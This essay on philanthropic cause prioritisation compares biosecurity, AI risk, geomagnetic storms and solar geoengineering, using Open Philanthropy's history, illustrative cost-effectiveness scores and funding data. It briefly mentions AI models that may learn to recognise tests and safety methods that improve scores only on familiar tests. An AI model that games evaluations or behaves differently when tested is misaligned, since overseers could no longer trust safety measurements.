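AI risk is more tractable than it was in 2016, when Karnofsky had to argue that anything useful could be done about it. Researchers can now test ideas on real systems, and some kinds of training work even in situations they did not cover. But funders can't yet tell reliably whether a model has become safer or has learned to recognise a test, and their money can't give evaluators powers that only a government can provide. AI still ranks below biosecurity on tractability, since a respirator works regardless of what an attacker intended.

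AI is more urgent than the other three risks. Ord's median date for transformative AI was 2038, while Lifland and colleagues expect a decisive step towards it in 2027. If the earlier date is right, only work that produces results within months will matter, such as evaluations and emergency plans. If Ord is right, training new researchers would be among the best uses of money. A funder who cannot tell which is correct should fund both kinds of work but favour work suited to the earlier date.

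## Choosing a small number of focus areas

A funder that has assessed each risk still has to decide which to take on and how many it can manage. Open Philanthropy reached this stage in March 2015, when its staff published informal ratings of about a dozen causes.

### The ratings of March 2015

| Risk | Level of risk | Opportunities for philanthropy | Need for a full-time specialist | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
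| Biosecurity | High | Relatively strong | Very high | 1 |
| AI | High | Highly uncertain | Low | 2 |
| Solar geoengineering | Medium-high | Possibly very strong | Medium | 2 |
| Geomagnetic storms | Medium-low | Relatively strong | Very low | 2 |

Biosecurity and AI had the same risk rating, so the staff put biosecurity first for other reasons. They knew of gaps in biosecurity that money could fill, whereas in AI they were waiting to see what Musk's $10 million would leave unfunded. Biosecurity was also large and complicated enough to occupy a specialist. The staff aimed to hire one for biosecurity but only to monitor AI.

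Their other ratings suggest that a cause needed both a serious risk and something to fund. They rated nuclear weapons a greater risk than geomagnetic storms but a lower priority (3), because they saw few suitable opportunities left. Antibiotic resistance had relatively strong opportunities but a low risk of global catastrophe, and came last (5). Multiplying the two factors would give much the same result, since a high score on one cannot make up for a very low score on the other.

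The staff used words instead of numbers, so it is hard to tell how large the differences were. They described the worst cases for both storms and solar geoengineering as plausible but dependent on several things going wrong together, yet they rated one risk medium-low and the other medium-high. That gap could mean a twofold difference or a hundredfold one.

### How the order changed

In June 2014, Berger would have picked biosecurity first, solar geoengineering second and AI third. Geomagnetic storms were not among his leading candidates. By March 2015, AI and geomagnetic storms ranked equally with solar geoengineering, while Roodman investigated the conflicting claims about storm damage.

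AI rose in priority again that summer. The staff spent a lot of time on a grant of about $1.2 million to the Future of Life Institute's research programme, and afterwards thought the field might now need a specialist. According to a September update on GiveWell's blog, interest in AI risk and the number of projects were both growing. This growth made the cause less neglected but also more attractive, because a specialist needs people to fund. In hindsight, the staff thought they had spent too long on the grant, at the expense of their search for a biosecurity specialist.

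That search ended in early 2016, about a year after it became the top priority. Karnofsky then made AI a major priority and set aside every global catastrophic risk except AI and biosecurity. In May he called AI a larger "bet" than any other focus area that year, though not necessarily in money.

Solar geoengineering seems to have lost its place because AI looked better and the staff had time for only a few causes. None of these updates mentions a discovery that made solar geoengineering look worse.

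### What a focus area requires

In 2014, Open Philanthropy's minimum commitment to a focus area was one staff member for several years and $5 million to $30 million a year. For solar geoengineering, even $5 million a year would have been half of what Berger thought the whole field received.

Open Philanthropy was limited more by staff than by money. At the start of 2015, only six people spent more than half their time on it. By April 2016, the team had roughly doubled and had specialists for four focus areas, including criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, but its managers had little time to train anyone else.

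In March 2015 the staff had tried to keep their options open with a long list of causes and a goal for each. They hoped to be close to at least one "big bet" (a full-time hire or a grant of at least $5 million) within six months. If they failed, they would narrow the list. Keeping a long list let them combine a good cause with a good opportunity, but it also made the final choice depend partly on who happened to be available.

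A focus area also needs enough work to fund, and a funder can't easily tell in advance whether there is enough. Karnofsky (2014), in *The Importance of Committing to Causes*, observed that people rarely ask for money, or even develop an idea, until they believe a funder is serious. For example, a team at the Pew Charitable Trusts didn't mention in its first conversation with his staff that it needed funding. His staff learned this only after saying they were looking for grants to make in criminal justice reform.

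The ratings for opportunities are therefore likely to be too low in causes a funder has not committed to. Some of the uncertainty about AI in 2015 may have come from this lack of commitment. Commitment can also narrow a funder's view. An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review compares a funder's programmes to the streetlight under which someone searches for lost keys because the light is better there.

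In a field with few researchers or organisations, a specialist may have to persuade people to start work before there is anything to fund. Open Philanthropy was unsure whether that would be wise for solar geoengineering. One-off grants avoid this problem, and in 2016 Karnofsky was willing to make some when a specific recipient was ready. They work best where the funder already knows the main organisations. But he also argued that people with the best new ideas are unlikely to approach a funder who makes one grant every couple of years.

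### A scoring example

The figures below are illustrative and use the three-factor formula to put numbers on the four assessments, with ranges in brackets. For biosecurity and AI, the chance of catastrophe ranges roughly from the superforecasters' estimate in the 2022 tournament to the experts' estimate. The other figures are guesses consistent with the earlier assessments.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe this century | Deaths if it happens | Share of the risk removed by doubling the work for ten years | Relevant spending a year |
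|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 3% (2–4%) | 1.2 billion | 4% (2–8%) | $1 billion |
| AI | 5% (2–12%) | 2.2 billion | 1% (0.2–5%) | $1 billion |
| Geomagnetic storms | 0.05% (0.01–0.25%) | 0.8 billion | 10% (5–20%) | $100 million |
| Solar geoengineering | 0.1% (0.02–0.5%) | 0.8 billion | 1% (−1 to 3%) | $50 million |

Here, a catastrophe means an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity. The average death toll is higher for biosecurity and AI because the example assumes that 1 in 20 biological catastrophes and 1 in 5 AI catastrophes would kill everybody. The figure for storms is the product of a 50 per cent chance of a storm like the one in 1859, a 1 per cent chance that such a storm destroys hundreds of transformers on several continents, and a 10 per cent chance that the resulting collapse kills a tenth of humanity.

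For biosecurity, 3 per cent of 1.2 billion is 36 million expected deaths. Doubling the work would prevent 4 per cent of them, or 1.44 million. An extra $10 million a year is a hundredth of a doubling, so it would prevent about 14,000. The next table gives this estimate for each risk, then shows how it differs when one assumption at a time is changed.

| Change | Biosecurity | AI | Storms | Solar geoengineering |
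|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14,000 | 11,000 | 4,000 | 1,600 |
| Chance of a storm like 1859's is 3%, not 50% | 14,000 | 11,000 | 240 | 1,600 |
| Chance of a storm like 1859's is 86% | 14,000 | 11,000 | 6,900 | 1,600 |
| The funder also counts 100 billion future people | 74,000 | 110,000 | 9,000 | 3,600 |
| Doubling AI work removes 0.2% of the risk | 14,000 | 2,200 | 4,000 | 1,600 |
| Doubling AI work removes 5% of the risk | 14,000 | 55,000 | 4,000 | 1,600 |

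The two storm probabilities come from Roodman's two statistical methods. Switching between them changes the score for storms nearly thirtyfold, but storms don't rank above AI or biosecurity with either one. The original figures put the probability of the storm at about 50%, so raising it to 100% would only double the score.

The chance that transformers burn out matters much more. If it were 10 per cent instead of 1, storms would score 40,000 and come first. A funder ranking these risks would therefore learn more from testing old transformers than from another study of how often storms happen.

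Counting future people puts AI first, because more of the possible AI catastrophes would kill everybody. But AI's score is only about one and a half times biosecurity's, and it would stay less than double however many future people the funder counted. For storms and solar geoengineering, the example assumes a 1 per cent chance that humanity never recovers from a catastrophe.

AI can rank anywhere from first to third, depending on how tractable the work is. AI falls behind geomagnetic storms only if the work is nearly futile and the funder ignores future people. A funder who thinks the work is nearly futile but counts 100 billion future people would still rank AI second, at about 22,000.

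Biosecurity ranks in the top two in every row, and AI ranks there in all but one. The order of geomagnetic storms and solar geoengineering is less stable, since solar geoengineering comes third if the lowest storm estimate is right. A funder with room for two focus areas would usually choose biosecurity and AI, as Open Philanthropy did.

With the original figures, though, the best score is only about nine times the worst, which is close by 80,000 Hours' standard. If several assumptions are wrong, the causes could rank in almost any order. A funder can therefore reasonably choose between causes with similar scores on practical grounds, such as whether it can hire a good specialist.

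### Preparing to live without electricity

*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) is less favourable to AI. It compares AI safety with preparing for a disaster that shuts down electricity and industry, which could be caused by an extreme solar storm, electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons, a cyberattack, or a pandemic that keeps essential workers at home.

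The preparations would help people survive without the grid rather than protect it. They include shortwave radio, government plans for moving people to food and water, and tested instructions for farming and making tools by hand. The radio network would cost about $5 million and have ten large stations and 4,000 receivers, enough for 80 per cent of the world's population to reach a receiver within a day without motor transport.

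Denkenberger and colleagues ran the calculation with two sets of inputs. Model 1 drew partly on a poll at a 2018 effective altruism conference, and model 2 used Sandberg's estimates. The table gives average values for the inputs. The value of a dollar is measured relative to that of a dollar for AI safety once that field has received $3 billion.

| Input or result | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
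| Yearly chance of losing nearly all industry worldwide | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Share of humanity's long-term potential lost if that happens | 16% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the preparations would prevent | 40% | 3% |
| Approximate cost of the preparations | $30 million | $50 million |
| Value of the next dollar | 5,000 times | 20 times |
| Value of the last dollar | 20 times | 0.05 times |
| Confidence that the last dollar beats AI safety | 88% | 50% |

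Both models give at least 99 per cent confidence that the next dollar is better spent on the preparations than on AI safety. Their results differ for the last dollar spent on the preparations, which in model 2 is worth a twentieth as much as a dollar spent on AI safety.

The high value of the next dollar depends heavily on assuming logarithmic returns. Denkenberger and colleagues estimated that less than $100,000 had gone directly to this work. If returns are logarithmic, a dollar spent at that point does 300 times as much good as one spent when the total has reached $30 million. But returns in new fields may instead grow with the square root of spending, which would reduce this ratio to about 17. If the average value of the programme stayed the same, the next dollar in model 2 would then be worth only two or three times as much as a dollar spent on AI safety.

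The probabilities are also high. Even model 2 implies about a 9 per cent chance per century of losing nearly all industry worldwide. The model covers other causes as well as storms, but Denkenberger and colleagues knew of no quantitative estimates for several of them, including a global cyberattack.

They tested the result by moving inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges. AI safety became the better use of the next dollar only after they changed seven inputs in model 1 or four in model 2. This is reassuring if the ranges are sound, but the test can't show whether they are too optimistic.

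The authors also had a stake in the answer. One of their listed affiliations is the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which had done nearly all the existing work and would be an obvious recipient of new funding. They replied that two of the four authors had also published on AI safety and that one model used outside opinions. This only partly addresses the concern, because the people they polled had just heard a presentation on the subject.

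The model is a reasonable basis for a small grant to start the work, but a much weaker basis for making that work a focus area. Even the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *New Paper on Artificial Intelligence, Solar Storms and Pandemics*, which announced the result, says AI safety should receive more money in total.

### Work that helps against several risks

Preparing to live without electricity would help after several kinds of disaster. In 2015, Open Philanthropy gave such cross-cutting work the same priority as AI. It was interested in forecasting new risks, making society more resilient and improving the governance of new technologies.

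Food security is another example, since a volcanic eruption, a nuclear war or extreme climate change could each ruin harvests. Suppose four equally deadly disasters each have a 1 per cent chance of happening, and a plan for feeding people would prevent a tenth of the deaths from any of them. The plan is worth as much as a measure that prevents 40 per cent of the deaths from only one of the disasters. It would also be useful even if the funder had misjudged which disaster was most likely.

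The staff nevertheless gave food security a priority of only 3, because they found no agreement on which projects were promising. Later research has left the choice of project open. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, modelled ways to feed people after a nuclear winter or abrupt climate change. In their 2021 comparison, preparing for the loss of industry was about ten times as cost-effective as preparing to feed people after those catastrophes under model 1, but only about a tenth as cost-effective under model 2.

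The staff thought that few disasters would kill everybody outside a disaster shelter and spare the people inside, although shelters sound useful against almost anything. They gave shelters a priority of 5.

Cross-cutting work is also hard to fit into an organisation built around causes, each with its own community of specialists. Experts on crops, radio and emergency planning may have little contact with each other, so one-off grants are often more practical than a new programme.

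### Concentrating or spreading

*Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) explained why Open Philanthropy did not put all its money into the cause that seemed likely to do the most good. Karnofsky used "worldview" to mean a set of debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving, such as the belief that future generations matter as much as people alive today. He thought a large funder should put substantial money behind each worldview it finds highly plausible.

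His main argument is that giving has diminishing returns. He guessed that once a funder gives tens of millions of dollars a year to a cause like AI, giving ten times as much would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a funder has enough money to give ten causes one share each, and a share does 5 units of good in the funder's favourite cause and 1 unit in each of the others. Spreading the money does 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, but putting all ten shares into the favourite does only 5 × 2 = 10. Concentrating would do more good only if one share did more than nine times as much good in the favourite as in each of the others.

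If returns to two causes diminish smoothly at the same rate, an equal split is better unless one cause is more than about four times as good as the other. AI and biosecurity differ by less than that in every row of the scoring example except the one where AI work is nearly futile.

The argument for diversification fails if one cause is thousands of times as good as the rest, and some people think this is true of work to protect the distant future. Karnofsky doubted that anyone should trust such extreme calculations, and he treated the plausible worldviews as roughly comparable. His judgement is defensible, but most of the argument depends on it.

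It can also be hard to compare worldviews at all, because the result can depend on the unit of value, and the beliefs themselves do not determine which unit to use. In a 2018 example from Open Philanthropy, there is a 50 per cent chance that a chicken's life matters 1 per cent as much as a person's, and a 50 per cent chance that it does not matter at all. If value is measured in human lives, a chicken is worth 0.5 per cent of a person on average, which is enough to favour cheap work that helps huge numbers of chickens. If it is measured in chicken lives, a person is worth 100 chickens on the first view and an astronomical number on the second, so the average overwhelmingly favours people.

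The funder therefore planned to divide its money into portions and judge each by its own standard. It expected to spend at least half on improving the long-term future. Biosecurity and AI would compete for much of the same portion, so worldview diversification explains the funder's additional work on farm animal welfare better than it explains the choice of two catastrophic risks. The case for working on both risks depends more on diminishing returns within each field.

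### Betting on work that will probably fail

Open Philanthropy also described its approach as "hits-based giving", in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures. It was open to funding work with more than a 90 per cent chance of failure. A grant with a 10 per cent chance of saving 5,000 lives saves 500 on average, the same as a grant that is certain to save 500.

There is some historical support for making bold grants. The Rockefeller Foundation funded research that helped start the Green Revolution, which greatly increased harvests in poorer countries. Katharine McCormick alone funded crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Successes like these are easier to find than failures, so they can't show how often bold grants succeed.

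This approach favoured AI more than Berger's deference to expert opinion had. A hits-based funder listens to experts but does not defer to them, because a cause that experts already support is less likely to be neglected.

The approach is harder to defend for global catastrophes than for medical research. McCormick could see that the pill worked, but a funder may never learn which grants, if any, prevented a catastrophe.

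Karnofsky thought that spreading money across causes would help a funder judge its own record. If ten causes each have a 10 per cent chance of a major success, the chance of at least one success is about 65 per cent. But the visible successes would mostly come from fields like criminal justice reform. They would be some evidence that the funder chooses well in general, but very little evidence that its AI grants had reduced any risk.

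Open Philanthropy was also willing to accept some risk of an intellectual bubble, since the people who best understand a neglected idea often know one another. Its safeguards included looking for the best counterarguments and consulting staff without personal ties to a grantee. These safeguards matter more in a hits-based approach than in others, because a funder that expects most of its grants to fail and outsiders to find its choices strange will not take either as a sign of a mistake.

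### Why a small donor can choose one cause

Karnofsky did not recommend worldview diversification to someone giving $100 a year, or even $100,000. Gifts that small barely reach diminishing returns, so the donor gains little by splitting them, and other donors will support other causes anyway.

Small donors can't hire a specialist or attract many proposals, so they can reasonably pick the cause they find most convincing and give through someone who knows it well. A donor who cares mainly about people alive today and wants to see results might choose biosecurity. One who gives great weight to future generations, and thinks AI safety work has a fair chance of succeeding, might choose AI.

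A very large funder, by contrast, would face sharply diminishing returns if it spent its whole budget in any one of these four fields. Coefficient Giving, for example, directed more than $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). For funders between the two extremes, staff and minimum budgets matter most. By Open Philanthropy's 2014 standard, a foundation with $10 million a year could afford at most two focus areas.

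## Reviewing the choice as evidence and funding change

A ranking of causes can go out of date within a few years, as Open Philanthropy's did for nuclear security when the MacArthur Foundation left the field. A funder that has hired specialists in two fields may not notice, because they spend their time on those fields and it may be nobody's job to watch the causes it turned down.

Even a cause that the staff like can wait for years. Open Philanthropy commissioned a report on lead poisoning that came out in 2021, but took another two and a half years to start serious work. Berger (2024) explains in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that at first another funder seemed to have the problem covered, then the staff wanted more research, and then they were waiting for a budget decision. Each postponement seemed reasonable at the time, but a date fixed in advance would have forced someone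 to decide.

Funders can't rely on results instead of a scheduled review. Years without a catastrophe are nearly as likely if the grants failed as if they worked, and a catastrophe would not show whether they worked, because even a programme that halves a risk leaves half of it in place.

### What a funder can check

Open Philanthropy's staff often attach predictions to the grants they recommend, such as a 70 per cent chance that a grantee will have staff in two more countries by a certain date. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reported that they had made 2,850 of these predictions and scored 743. The average Brier score, which is the mean squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), was 0.217. Perfect foresight scores 0 and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25, so the staff did somewhat better than chance. Events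 they thought at least 90 per cent likely happened only slightly more than half the time, but that group contained just eight predictions.

The staff usually scored their own predictions, and only 13 per cent of the predictions were about events four or more years ahead. Many concerned matters such as hiring or grant renewal. The predictions can help show whether the staff judge grantees well, but they provide little evidence about whether the staff chose the right cause.

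The forecasts behind a choice of cause are harder to score. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, studied past forecasts covering ten or more years and found it difficult to learn much from them, partly because many were too vague to judge. In 2016 Karnofsky made a fairly precise forecast of at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, called it "very prescient in hindsight". Rapid progress supports it, but the 20 years run until 2036, and a single outcome can't show whether 10 per cent was the right figure. In Coefficient Giving's 2026 letter, Berger also admitted that people who expected powerful AI soon had predicted much more accurately than he had.

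It is easier to see whether grants built a field. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that trained software engineers for AI safety. The project became MATS, which began with five fellows and now trains around 100 people at a time. MATS reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. But it accepts only 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, and people that capable might have entered the field anyway. A better test would compare its alumni with the applicants it narrowly rejected.

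A funder can also check whether other funders followed it into the area. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation pledged to grant $1 billion over the next year. The *AI safety funder bulletin* forecasts that about $250 million of the foundation's money will go to AI safety in 2026. This new money makes each further dollar from the early funders less valuable, whether it came because they persuaded others or because of ChatGPT.

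Funding figures need checking most often because they can change suddenly. Before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, Open Philanthropy expected the FTX Future Fund to give tens of billions of dollars to work on catastrophic risks. Berger later said it had expected this "very wrongly". The collapse cut the total funding that Open Philanthropy expected for the field by more than half. If returns are logarithmic, a cut of that size more than doubles the value of the next dollar. This was one reason Open Philanthropy decided to roughly double its own spending on these risks over the next few years.

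### How Coefficient Giving divides its money

Coefficient Giving has one fund for AI, one for biosecurity and one for other work on global catastrophic risks. According to its *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, the third fund has made more than 250 grants worth over $400 million. It pays for academic research, career support and building up the field, including the effective altruism movement. But the funder says its main concerns are AI and bioengineering, so a proposal to test old power transformers is not an obvious fit for this fund.

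The table shows what Coefficient Giving has committed to its two focus areas.

| Year | AI safety, security and field-building | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | Over $150 million by late summer |

AI received about 85 per cent of the combined total in both 2024 and 2025. In 2026 one AI grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, was about as large as all the funding biosecurity had received by late summer.

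That split is lopsided if an extra dollar does about as much good in either field, as the scoring example suggested. The funder is expanding its AI work so fast mainly because transformative AI may arrive within a few years. This is a good reason to hurry, but it also applies to biosecurity if AI makes biological attacks easier.

In 2025, AI and biosecurity made up roughly 40 per cent of the money Coefficient Giving directed to all causes. The 2026 share is harder to calculate. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the funder is on track to give away $2 billion. About half of that is a one-off increase for GiveWell's recommended health charities, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Adding the AI and biosecurity commitments to this increase gives more than $2 billion,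 probably because some grants cover several years.

Berger promised in 2024 to revisit the balance between catastrophic risks and global health before the end of 2026. A public deadline is useful, but this one doesn't require anyone to reconsider nuclear weapons or geomagnetic storms.

### The mistakes it has published

Berger thought the organisation had hired too slowly for its work on catastrophic risks. Grantmaking there grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the programme staff only doubled. A year later, he wrote that the organisation had also spent too slowly on technical AI safety in 2024, at roughly $50 million, and that nobody had clearly been in charge of preventing the theft of AI models. He had also failed to predict how strongly opponents would organise against AI safety rules.

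Open Philanthropy regretted one large purchase too. It had helped buy Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford, when FTX's promises made money seem plentiful. It later asked the owner to sell. Berger wished he had objected, because the purchase became a symbol of hypocrisy and hurt the reputations of people who had nothing to do with it.

Few foundations are this candid. But most of these admissions are about doing too little, too slowly, in causes the funder had already chosen, and the natural remedy is to do more in those same causes. Berger does not use either review to reconsider the risks that Open Philanthropy rejected in 2016.

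### Funders who chose differently

Jeff Skoll, the first president of eBay, set up the Skoll Global Threats Fund around 2010 to work on climate change, pandemics, water security, nuclear proliferation and conflict in the Middle East. The fund spent $100 million and closed at the end of 2017. Its pandemic and climate programmes became separate organisations, and the Skoll Foundation took back the work on peace and security.

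Giving Evidence's *What the Skoll Global Threats Fund learnt with its $100 million* (2017) suggests that the fund failed, since Skoll would presumably have given it more money if it had been making progress. The lack of further money is weak evidence of failure, because the fund described itself as a limited-life organisation.

The article's criticism of the demand for quick, measurable results is stronger. The fund ended its Middle East programme early because it was "unlikely to have any measurable impact in the near term", but peace talks often produce few visible results until they succeed. The article's author was a friend of the man who ran that programme, though the argument doesn't depend on their friendship. The fund also spread its money thinly. Its $100 million over eight years works out to $2.5 million a year for each threat, half of Open Philanthropy's minimum for a focus area.

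Three funders active today support AI safety but differ in what else they support. Founders Pledge helps entrepreneurs give money away, Longview Philanthropy advises major donors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund advises Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, on which grants to make. The table is based mainly on Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program*, Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Longview's total comes from the *AI safety funder bulletin*.

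| Funder | Current priorities | How it chooses | Money in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Pledge | Great-power conflict and nuclear risk, AI, biosecurity | Looks for gaps that the largest funders are too slow or politically constrained to fill | $1.7 million from its catastrophic risks fund |
| Longview Philanthropy | AI, nuclear weapons | Concentrates on advising major donors, where it thinks it has an advantage | About $60 million |
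| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mostly AI, some biosecurity | Combines evaluators' estimates of what each extra dollar would do | $34.3 million |

Founders Pledge thinks humanity can't manage dangerous technologies unless the great powers cooperate, so it funds unofficial talks between rival countries. Philanthropists give only $1 million to $4 million a year to such programmes involving the United States. Founders Pledge's largest grant of 2025, $400,000, was for research on how to stop a nuclear war after it has begun, according to its *GCR Fund Impact Report*.

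In 2025 Founders Pledge and Longview joined two other funders, Carnegie and PAX sapiens, to start the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. Nearly 500 applicants answered its first call, and it gave 12 of them a total of $5.44 million, about the same as the yearly funding gap that Toma expected MacArthur to leave. The acceptance rate of about 1 in 40 suggests that money is scarce, although many rejected proposals may have been weak. The consortium issued a second call in April 2026, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026).

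In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, twelve evaluators each estimated how much good each applicant would do with more money, and Tallinn decided how much to trust each evaluator. They recommended $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which works on screening DNA orders, but only $30,000 for ALLFED, which has done much of the work on surviving without electricity. They evidently did not accept ALLFED's argument that its next dollar was worth far more than one spent on AI safety.

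Donors who want to spread small gifts across several risks now have fewer options. Longview is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, which had raised money from more than 2,000 donors for work on AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. The Long-Term Future Fund is also closing, and a new fund for AI alone supports much of the same work, as *Closing the LTFF* explains.

### What agreement among funders shows

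Suppose each funder has a 70 per cent chance of picking the better of two causes. If four funders reach the same answer independently, the odds that they are right are about 30 to 1. If all four follow one adviser, the odds are only 7 to 3.

The agreement on AI is closer to the second case. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists who depend on a tiny number of advisers. Tallinn and Moskovitz are both funding a new grantmaking programme, Lightcone Commons. Outside checks are scarce too. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that only one of the eight possible evaluators it approached in 2026 was available and ready for assessment. Future donors may have even more in common. TNW expects much of the new money for scrutinising AI to come from shares in AI companies, so those donors could all lose money at once.

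Skoll's choice of pandemics is better evidence for biosecurity than another endorsement from this circle would be, because he made it before Open Philanthropy existed.

The disagreement about nuclear weapons may be more useful to a reviewer. Founders Pledge and Longview share much of Coefficient Giving's outlook, but they work on a risk it dropped because it considered the field crowded. Perhaps they saw that the field had become less crowded after MacArthur left. Or they may only be filling a gap left by the largest funder, which would make sense even if that funder had chosen correctly. A new count of the field's funding would help show which explanation is right.

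### Signals for changing course

A funder can make a review harder to avoid by writing down in advance which signals would change its mind. Someone outside the programmes should check these signals every year, because programme staff have a stake in keeping them open. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Risk | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Geomagnetic storms | In independent tests, more than 10% of a representative sample of old transformers fail at the currents a once-a-century storm would send through them | Reopen |
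| Solar geoengineering | One government commits $100 million to equipment for deployment | Reopen |
| Biosecurity | Relevant spending by others exceeds $3.5 billion a year for two years | Wind down |
| AI | Fewer than 1 in 10 safety methods funded over three years halve misbehaviour in tests their developers have not seen | Leave, or move the money to other AI work |

For storms, a transformer failure rate above 10 per cent would mean losing more than 200 transformers in the United States alone. The scoring example put the chance of losses on that scale across several continents at 1 per cent. Even a modest rise in that estimate would change the ranking, because storms would overtake AI at 3 per cent and biosecurity at 4 per cent. The funder may have to pay for the tests itself, but a one-off grant could cover them.

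For solar geoengineering, $100 million is more than all governments combined had spent on the field through 2025, but only about 3 per cent of the estimated cost of starting a deployment programme. Ordinary research is therefore unlikely to trigger this signal, and the funder should still have some years before large-scale use. Growth in research funding alone is a poor reason to return, because it makes the field more crowded.

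In the scoring example, relevant spending on biosecurity was $1 billion a year. If that rose to about $3.5 billion, an extra dollar spent on biosecurity would do no more good than one spent on storms. The funder should count only money that others have spent, not what governments propose. Requiring spending to be above the threshold for two years keeps a brief surge after an outbreak from triggering the signal.

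The AI threshold is meant to detect methods that improve scores only on familiar tests, as one method tried by Kutasov and colleagues did. If nearly all methods failed this way, AI could rank below storms in the scoring example. A funder who also counts future people would still rank AI second, and should keep funding AI work but move the money to independent evaluation and emergency planning.
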